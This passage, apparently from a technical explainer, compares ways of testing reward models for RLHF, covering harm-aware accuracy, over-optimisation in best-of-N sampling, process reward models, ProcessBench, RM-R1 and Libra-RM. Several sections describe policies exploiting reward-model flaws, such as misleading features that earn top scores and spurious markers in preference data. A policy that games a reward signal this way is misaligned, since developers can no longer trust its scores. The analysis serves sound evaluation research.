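where $y^+$ is the chosen response and the $y^-_k$ are the rejected ones. Say the chosen response scores 0.2 and the rejected one 0.6. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error. If the policy's own answers average 1.0, harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because training would push the policy away from both responses. If they average 0.5, it is an error on both measures. The tester has to sample answers from the policy to estimate the average, but this costs little compared with an RLHF run.

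The team trained four small policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with 13 reward models each, again using ArmoRM as the standard of true quality. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in quality better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model that scored highest on it usually lost less of the possible gain. Another variant gave less weight to responses that the policy was unlikely to write, but it didn't help consistently.

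Even so, every correlation was below 0.4 and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.8, so the results for any one policy can't show that either measure works. The overall pattern was similar when the team measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, used other prompts or had a GPT model judge the trained policies.

Harm-aware accuracy can never be lower than ordinary accuracy, and it can be misleadingly high. A reward model that overrates everything the policy writes will score the rejected responses below the policy's average and pass nearly every item, however it scores the chosen ones. This is a real risk when the test responses come from other language models, so testers should also report ordinary accuracy on the policy's own answers.

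### Over-optimisation

A reward model can pass all these tests and still fail if the developer optimises against it for too long. Its scores keep rising while true quality falls, as in the Atari experiment. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, true quality levelled off sooner, and sometimes fell, when the policy was trained on an imperfect reward model rather than on ArmoRM's own scores. Policies trained with more accurate reward models usually reached a given level of true quality with less drift from the starting policy.

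An example shows why pairwise accuracy is a poor predictor of this in best-of-N sampling. Suppose a policy solves a problem 60% of the time and makes an ordinary mistake 39.5% of the time. The other 0.5% of the time, it writes a wrong answer with a misleading feature that makes the reward model score it above all other answers. The reward model makes no other errors, so it correctly orders 98.75% of pairs of right and wrong answers. It returns a right answer if at least one of the N answers is right and none has the misleading feature, which happens with probability $0.995^N - 0.395^N$.

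| Answers sampled (N) | Chance that the selected answer is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 4 | 96% |
| 16 | 92% |
| 64 | 73% |
| 256 | 28% |
| 1,024 | 1% |

Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model that ranks every possible answer correctly is always the best choice for best-of-N sampling. However, one that is 98.75% accurate can be worse than no selection. A test with one wrong answer per problem would almost never include the wrong answers that the reward model scores too highly. To find them, a tester has to sample as many answers as the developer plans to use and check the highest-scoring ones.

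In RLHF, the equivalent check is to measure the policy's true performance at several points during training. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each setup, which is the one a careful developer would use. Their results therefore don't show how quickly performance would have fallen with further training, or whether the rate would have differed among the nine reward models that produced equally good policies.

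## Reward models that check steps or reason before scoring

Most of the failures described so far come from scalar reward models. Process reward models can show where a solution goes wrong, and generative reward models can work through the problem before scoring the solution. Both do better than scalar models on some reasoning tests, but process reward models need expensive labels and generative ones need far more computing for each judgement.

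### Where step labels come from

People can label the steps of a solution, as they did for PRM800K, the dataset behind RewardBench's mathematics pairs. This is slow and costly because annotators have to follow each solution line by line.

A cheaper way to label steps is to sample continuations from a language model. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested this method at scale in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. The model continues the solution from the end of a given step eight times, and a program compares each final answer with the answer key. A "hard" label marks the step as correct if any of the eight continuations reaches the right answer. A "soft" label is the fraction that do, so three successes give 0.375.

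Both kinds of label measure whether the model can still reach the right answer after a step, not whether the step itself is correct. A strong language model may notice a mistake and fix it, so the wrong step gets a good label. On a hard problem, all eight continuations may fail even after a correct step, which then gets a bad label.

Suppose 10% of continuations from a step succeed. The step may be wrong, with the model occasionally recovering, or it may be right, with hard work remaining. In either case, all eight continuations fail with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%, so the label doesn't distinguish the wrong step from the right one. On an easy problem, 90% of continuations from a correct step might succeed, making the chance that all eight fail negligible. The labels are therefore likely to get worse as problems get harder.

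An estimate of future success is useful, for example, for deciding which of several half-finished solutions to continue. Zhang and colleagues call a network that makes this estimate a value model. Errors arise when a developer uses a value model to identify which step is wrong.

### What ProcessBench measures

ProcessBench is a test of exactly that skill. People marked the first wrong step in each solution, or marked the solution as free of errors, and the model has to give the same answer. Its score is

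$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_{\text{flawed}}\,a_{\text{sound}}}{a_{\text{flawed}} + a_{\text{sound}}},$$

where $a_{\text{flawed}}$ is the share of flawed solutions in which the model finds the first wrong step, and $a_{\text{sound}}$ is the share of sound solutions that it passes. (IF-RewardBench's F1 has the same form but combines precision and recall.) A model that passes everything scores zero.

The problems come from GSM8K (grade-school math), MATH (competition math), and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Zhang and colleagues trained four process reward models from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, using different step labels. The table gives F1 in percent.

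| Source of step labels | Solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling (the public Math-Shepherd dataset) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |
| Sampling (the team's own data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| A language-model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same solutions and differ only in the labels. Sampling scores 13 points higher on grade-school math and 16 points lower on Omni-MATH. Human labels gave the best results on the three harder test sets, even though they made up the smallest training set and covered only MATH problems.

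A low F1 can result from two opposite faults. On Omni-MATH, the model trained on Math-Shepherd accepted 95% of correct solutions but found only 4% of the errors. The model trained on the team's own sampled labels found 12% of the errors and rejected nearly half of the correct solutions. It may have learned to treat solutions to hard problems as wrong, which is roughly what I would expect from training on labels based on the chance of success. A tester should always report the two accuracies along with the F1.

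Combining the judge with sampling worked better than sampling alone. Zhang and colleagues kept only solutions where the two methods agreed on where the error was. This discarded about 60% of the data, yet the resulting model did about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. After filtering, hard labels also clearly beat soft ones.

### Scores from easy to hard problems

The team then trained two larger-scale models on filtered data and compared them with other kinds of judge. The last two rows below come from *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), in which Jia, Fang and colleagues trained both models from the same 7B Qwen model.

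| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (process) | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (process) | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B (scalar) | 43.5 | 47.2 | 37.6 | 27.4 | 38.9 |
| GPT-4o (chat judge) | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| o1-mini (reasoning judge) | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
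| LCA, 2026 (process, final-answer labels only) | 65.7 | 48.7 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 40.2 |
| PQM, in the 2026 comparison (process, sampled labels) | 55.7 | 43.9 | 28.5 | 24.5 | 38.1 |

Every model in the table does worse on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K. The drop is 11 points for o1-mini (an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024), 16 for each of the Qwen process models, and 46 for LCA. Harder problems probably also have longer solutions, which give a model more steps to choose from when locating the error, so the harder mathematics probably doesn't account for the whole drop.

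The 2026 scores are low because Jia and colleagues worked on a harder version of the task. Their method, LCA, uses no step labels at all, only whether the final answer was right. The network gives each partial solution, ending at step $t$, a probability $p_t$ that it already contains an error. Training then compares the final-answer label with a weighted sum of these probabilities,

$$\hat p = \sum_t w_t\,p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}},$$

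so the most suspicious parts count most. With $\alpha = 1$ and probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the sum is 0.45, compared with a plain average of 0.33 and a maximum of 0.8. Taking the maximum would match the idea that one wrong step ruins a solution, but when the team tried it, the network gave meaningful scores only at the last step.

With the same Math-Shepherd solutions and the same base model, training on sampled step labels gave an average F1 of 27.8, while LCA, which uses no step labels, reached 40.2. LCA's lead over PQM, the next best method, comes entirely from the two easier sets. PQM did better on the two harder sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, though LCA led on both with a smaller Llama base model. According to the paper, LCA still trails models trained on human step labels, so its scores don't show the best that process reward models could do in 2026.

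### Combining step scores

To rank whole solutions, a developer has to turn several step scores into one. The usual choices are the minimum, the product and the last score. Take two solutions with four steps each:

| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

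If each score is the probability that the step is correct, solution A probably has an error at step 2, and B should win, as it does when solutions are ranked by their lowest score. If each score is instead the chance of reaching the right answer from that point, A only looked unpromising after step 2. A solved the difficult part in its later steps, and the last score reflects that, so A should win.

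Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in best-of-8 sampling. The last step's score worked best for models trained on sampled labels, while the minimum and the product of the step scores worked better for models trained on labels from people or a judge. The product also penalises longer solutions. Ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60, while four steps at 0.90 give 0.66, so the longer solution scores lower even though each of its steps is more likely to be right.

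A developer who downloads a process reward model has to find out how its makers labelled the steps before choosing a rule for combining the step scores. Checking which step usually gets the lowest score is also useful. In four of the public models that Zhang and colleagues examined, it was the final step in more than 40% of solutions. That step normally contains the answer, so using the minimum score often meant judging the answer alone.

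### Whether finding errors helps to choose answers

Better error detection has brought only small gains in best-of-N sampling. In one test, a 7B Qwen model answered each question in seven mathematics and science sets eight times. On average across the sets, at least one of the eight answers was right for 74.7% of questions. Picking the most common answer, which requires no reward model, gave the right answer for 66.2%. Using the 7B process model from the second table to pick the answer raised this to 67.6%, and using the 72B one raised it to 69.3%.

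The scalar model of the same size, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, reached 68.9%. The two 72B models are 39 points apart on ProcessBench but 0.4 points apart when they choose answers. Step scores from these models add almost nothing for a developer who needs only the right final answer.

A worse checker can also score higher on best-of-N accuracy. A model trained on the team's own sampled labels chose slightly more right answers than one trained on human labels (65.9% against 64.9%), though it was far worse at finding errors. Best-of-N accuracy depends only on the final answer, so a model loses a point when it marks down a solution that reached the right answer by faulty steps.

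ProcessBench has 521 such solutions. Across all of them, the 72B process model found the error in 66%, the 7B one in 56%, the model trained on PRM800K in 33%, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd in under 4%. The published averages for this test are less reliable because they give the GSM8K part, which has seven solutions, the same weight as the Omni-MATH part, which has 259.

LCA's advantage over majority voting also depends on the policy that generates the solutions. Jia and colleagues used LCA to choose among 64 solutions per problem on MATH-500. With solutions from Qwen2.5-7B, LCA was right on 71.4% of problems and majority voting on 70.6%. With solutions from the much weaker Mistral-7B, LCA was right on 35.4% and majority voting on 22.8%.

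### Reworded and logically broken solutions

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested whether process reward models react to the right kind of change. They had GPT-4o edit ProcessBench solutions, then measured how much each solution's score changed. The table gives the average change in score for two 7B models whose scores run from 0 to 1.

| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
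|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make them wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make them more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |

The first four rows are encouraging, given how much paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of scalar models in *reWordBench*. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because the rows show changes in scores and *reWordBench* measures changes in rankings. If a correct and a wrong solution score only 0.02 apart, a shift of 0.03 can still reverse their ranking.

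The false assumption usually lowered the score the Qwen model gave by almost the full amount, but in a substantial number of cases the score barely moved. The scores Skywork's model gave changed little on average. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these models detect fluent text more than they verify reasoning.

That claim is stronger than this test can support. The team used the last step's score for Skywork's model, because that model estimates the chance of success, and the lowest step score for the Qwen model. In the paper's example, GPT-4o adds an assumption to a remainder calculation that two numbers are greater than 20. If the later steps ignore the assumption, the final answer is still right, so a model that predicts success should not lower its score much. The small change in score is a fault only if the developer wants to know whether each step is valid. Some ProcessBench solutions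 were also wrong before GPT-4o edited them, and if the team included those, their scores had little room to fall.

### How RM-R1 learns to reason before judging

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained generative reward models that write out a comparison of two responses. The model first classifies the prompt as a chat or reasoning task. For chat, it writes weighted criteria, such as 40% for accuracy, and judges the responses against them. For reasoning, it solves the problem and then compares both responses with its solution.

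One group of RM-R1 models is trained in two stages. Each model first imitates about 8,700 written judgements from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Roughly 25% of these had originally reached the wrong verdict, and OpenAI's o3 rewrote those after being told the right one. The model then judges about 64,000 labelled pairs several times each, and reinforcement learning with GRPO gives it +1 for every right verdict and −1 for every wrong one. A second group starts from Qwen models that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, so it skips the first stage.

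On RewardBench's Reasoning section, the untrained 32B chat model scored 86.3%. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 94.4%, and telling the model to treat reasoning tasks separately raised it to 96.3%. Adding the imitation stage lowered it to 95.2% but raised the Chat score by 3 points.

Chen and colleagues also found a serious flaw in their training data. In about 30% of the Skywork preference set, mostly mathematics and code, every rejected response contained a marker that opens a new chat turn, and no chosen response did. A reward model could label those pairs perfectly from the marker alone, so the team removed them. Others who train on a public preference set can check for tokens that appear only in the chosen responses or only in the rejected ones.

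### RM-R1 against scalar models

The table compares RM-R1 with scalar models of roughly the same size. Scores are in percent, and the last column shows the average score on RM-Bench's hard comparisons across all four subject areas.

| Model | Type | RewardBench Reasoning | RM-Bench mathematics | RM-Bench code | RM-Bench hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 96.2 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 46.6 |
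| InternLM2-7B-Reward | Scalar | 94.5 | 71.4 | 49.7 | 45.1 |
| RM-R1, 7B, from Qwen chat model | Reasoning | 86.7 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 59.7 |
| RM-R1, 7B, from reasoning model | Reasoning | 87.0 | 83.9 | 56.2 | 68.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 96.1 | 54.7 | 53.2 | 54.9 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | Scalar | 95.8 | 66.8 | 56.7 | 50.7 |
| RM-R1, 32B, from Qwen chat model | Reasoning | 95.2 | 80.2 | 66.8 | 70.4 |
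| RM-R1, 32B, from reasoning model | Reasoning | 96.8 | 91.8 | 74.1 | 76.7 |

On RewardBench, the small reasoning models score 8 to 10 points below the small scalar ones. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong answer is more detailed or better formatted, the reasoning models score at least 13 points higher. The hard comparisons are the better guide because RewardBench's mathematics pairs contain surface cues that favour scalar models. Style affects the reasoning models' scores much less. The gap between easy and hard comparisons is 8 points for the small RM-R1 built on a reasoning model and 42 points for the 8B Skywork model.

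Reasoning before scoring helps 7B models little on code. Both RM-R1 models of that size score within 2 points of the Skywork model, and all three are close to guessing. Only the 32B models improve much. A judge that must first solve the task gains little from reasoning if it can't write the program itself.

The table also probably overstates the value of written reasoning, because the models differ in base model and training data. Chen and colleagues ran a fairer test by training the 32B Qwen model on all the same data as RM-R1, but to name the better response without reasoning. It scored 75.4% on RM-Bench overall, against 79.1% for RM-R1 and 67.3% for the 27B Skywork model. So about 8 of the 12 points by which RM-R1 beat Skywork did not require reasoning. On RewardBench, reasoning added only half a point.

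The scalar models in this comparison date from 2024, and newer ones, such as Skywork-Reward-V2, are stronger.

### How Libra-RM learns to mark single solutions

Zhou and colleagues trained their own judges, Libra-RM, alongside Libra Bench. They had language models solve mathematics problems with known answers and checked each solution against the known answer to get the correct verdict. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote judgements of these solutions, and the team fine-tuned a 32B Qwen model on the judgements that reached the correct verdict.

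Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict minus a penalty for length,

$$\max\left(\frac{L - L_{\text{exp}}}{L_{\max} - L_{\text{exp}}},\,0\right),$$

where $L$ is the length of the judgement, $L_{\text{exp}}$ the expected length and $L_{\max}$ the longest allowed. If the expected length is 8,000 tokens and the maximum 16,000, a right verdict that takes 12,000 tokens earns 0.5. Both stages also included ordinary problems for the model to solve. In a test of the first stage, these raised accuracy on Libra Bench from 76.2% to 77.1%, a gain small enough to be chance.

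Libra-RM-32B-MATH, a version that only marks single solutions as right or wrong, scored 81.7% on Libra Bench. The best scalar model scored 66.6%, but the benchmark's single cut-off puts scalar models at a disadvantage. JudgeBench is a fairer comparison because it needs only a ranking. The general version, Libra-RM-32B, scored 77.1% there, compared with 64.3% for the 27B Skywork model and 63.4% for the 20B InternLM2 model. On the correctness half of PPE, it scored 77.3%, compared with 56.6% for the Skywork model and 63.0% for the InternLM2 model.

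Most of Libra-RM-32B-MATH's remaining errors are of the harmful kind, where it accepts a wrong solution. On Libra Bench, it accepted 89% of the right solutions but also 25% of the wrong ones. The benchmark has equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, but a developer's own problems won't. Suppose a policy solves 20% of a set of hard problems and the reward model keeps the same error rates. Out of every 100 solutions, it would accept about 18 right ones and 20 wrong ones, so more than half of the accepted solutions would be wrong.

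### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

In the reinforcement-learning stages of RM-R1 and Libra-RM, the reward depends only on the verdict, not on the reasons given for it. A judge gets full reward even if it picks the right response by luck, for example after claiming to see a sign error that isn't there. If a judge finds the real mistake in 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest, it scores 80%, and a quarter of its right verdicts are guesses. Accuracy alone can't distinguish it from a judge that understands 80% of the pairs and gets the others wrong.

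*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) proposes measuring how well a judge's reasons agree with human reasons, which it calls rationale consistency. For mathematics, a tester can do something similar with solutions from ProcessBench, where people have marked the first wrong step. The tester asks the judge to name the error as well as give a verdict, then counts how many correct verdicts come with the correct error. The judge's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict, but a wrong reason is at least a warning that the judge may fail on unfamiliar problems.

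### The cost of each judgement

A process reward model takes about as much compute to run as a scalar one. It processes the solution once and outputs a score at the end of each step, so nearly all the extra work is in producing the labels. With eight continuations per step, labelling one ten-step solution takes 80.

Reasoning judges use more computing than scalar reward models for each judgement. The amount is roughly proportional to the size of the model times the number of tokens it reads and writes. To compare two 1,000-token solutions, an 8B scalar model reads 2,000 tokens. A 32B reasoning judge that reads the same text and writes 4,000 tokens needs about 12 times as much computing. The delay grows by more than that, because the judge has to write its tokens one after another. When Ren and colleagues timed judges of instruction following, a 32B reasoning model took about 100 times as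 long as a 7B model that wrote nothing.

Cutting the reasoning short saves money but lowers accuracy. Chen and colleagues trained and tested a 14B judge with reasoning limits between 512 and 8,192 tokens, and it was more accurate with longer limits.

The format of the judgement also affects how many judgements best-of-N sampling needs. For 16 answers, a scalar model gives 16 scores. A judge that compares two answers at a time, like RM-R1, needs 15 comparisons for a knockout tournament and 120 to compare every pair. Libra-RM-32B-MATH needs 16 judgements, but each is only a yes or no, so several answers will often tie for first.

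Chen and colleagues argue, without measurements, that developers can avoid most of the delay a judge adds to RLHF by having the policy write its next batch of answers while the judge scores the last one. If both take equally long, the judge adds almost no waiting time. The judge would still need its own hardware, and the policy would write each batch before learning from the scores of the previous one.

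### Reasoning only when the score is uncertain

Hybrid designs use both types of model to reduce computation. A fast model scores the two responses first, and its scores are final unless they are close, in which case the slow judge evaluates the pair. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) is one such design.

Suppose a scalar model's scores are far apart on 70% of pairs, and that it is right on 95% of those pairs and 60% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 84.5%. If a reasoning judge is used for the rest and is right on 85% of them, overall accuracy rises to 92%. Based on the computing figures above, this takes an average of 4.6 times as much computing per pair as the scalar model alone, compared with 12 times for using the reasoning judge on every pair.

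This works only if the quick score is uncertain when it is wrong, and on unfamiliar data it often isn't. When LeVine and colleagues translated the responses, the reward model seems to have stayed about as confident while its accuracy fell. In a hybrid, many of those errors would never reach the slow judge, and neither would a well-formatted wrong solution that gets a high score. Someone testing a hybrid should use data from the new domain, measure accuracy separately on the pairs decided by the quick score alone, and have the slow judge check a random sample of those pairs.

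### Where answer checkers have replaced learned rewards

Many developers have stopped using learned rewards for problems with known answers. Zhou and colleagues note that reinforcement learning for reasoning models now relies mainly on rules or reference answers. Checking answers this way takes little compute and is usually accurate, and the policy has no learned scorer to exploit.

Answer checkers need a reference answer for every problem and an output format from which a program can extract the result. They also don't evaluate the steps. Zhang and colleagues had people examine solutions with correct final answers. A substantial share contained faulty steps, and that share rose with difficulty. A policy trained only on answer checks therefore gets full reward for some bad reasoning, more often on hard problems.

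Zhou and colleagues tested whether a reasoning judge could replace reference answers. They had Libra-RM-32B-MATH and six other judges mark a policy's solutions without them, then trained the policy on those marks with DPO. With Libra-RM's marks, a 7B Qwen policy rose from 55.5% to 57.7% on the 2024 AIME and from 39.2% to 43.3% on the 2025 AIME. An 8B Llama policy rose from 30.7% to 35.4% on the 2025 problems. Each score comes from 32 attempts at each of 30 problems, with a margin of error of up to 3 points, so the smallest gain could be due to chance. Judges that were more accurate on Libra Bench generally produced better policies.

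These are still problems of the kind that have answer keys, and so were the mathematics problems that supplied Libra-RM's training verdicts. The experiment supports using such a judge on new competition problems that nobody has solved yet. It is much weaker evidence for tasks where no final answer exists to compare:

- proofs
- programs without tests, or whose tests miss important cases
- explanations and arguments in subjects such as history or law
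- instructions about tone, role or content that code can't check

On these tasks, a judge has to assess the argument itself. ProcessBench comes closest to testing this, but it covers only math problems with a final answer. A developer who needs a reward model for proofs could have experts mark the first wrong step in a few hundred of the policy's own attempts, and use the marked attempts as the test.
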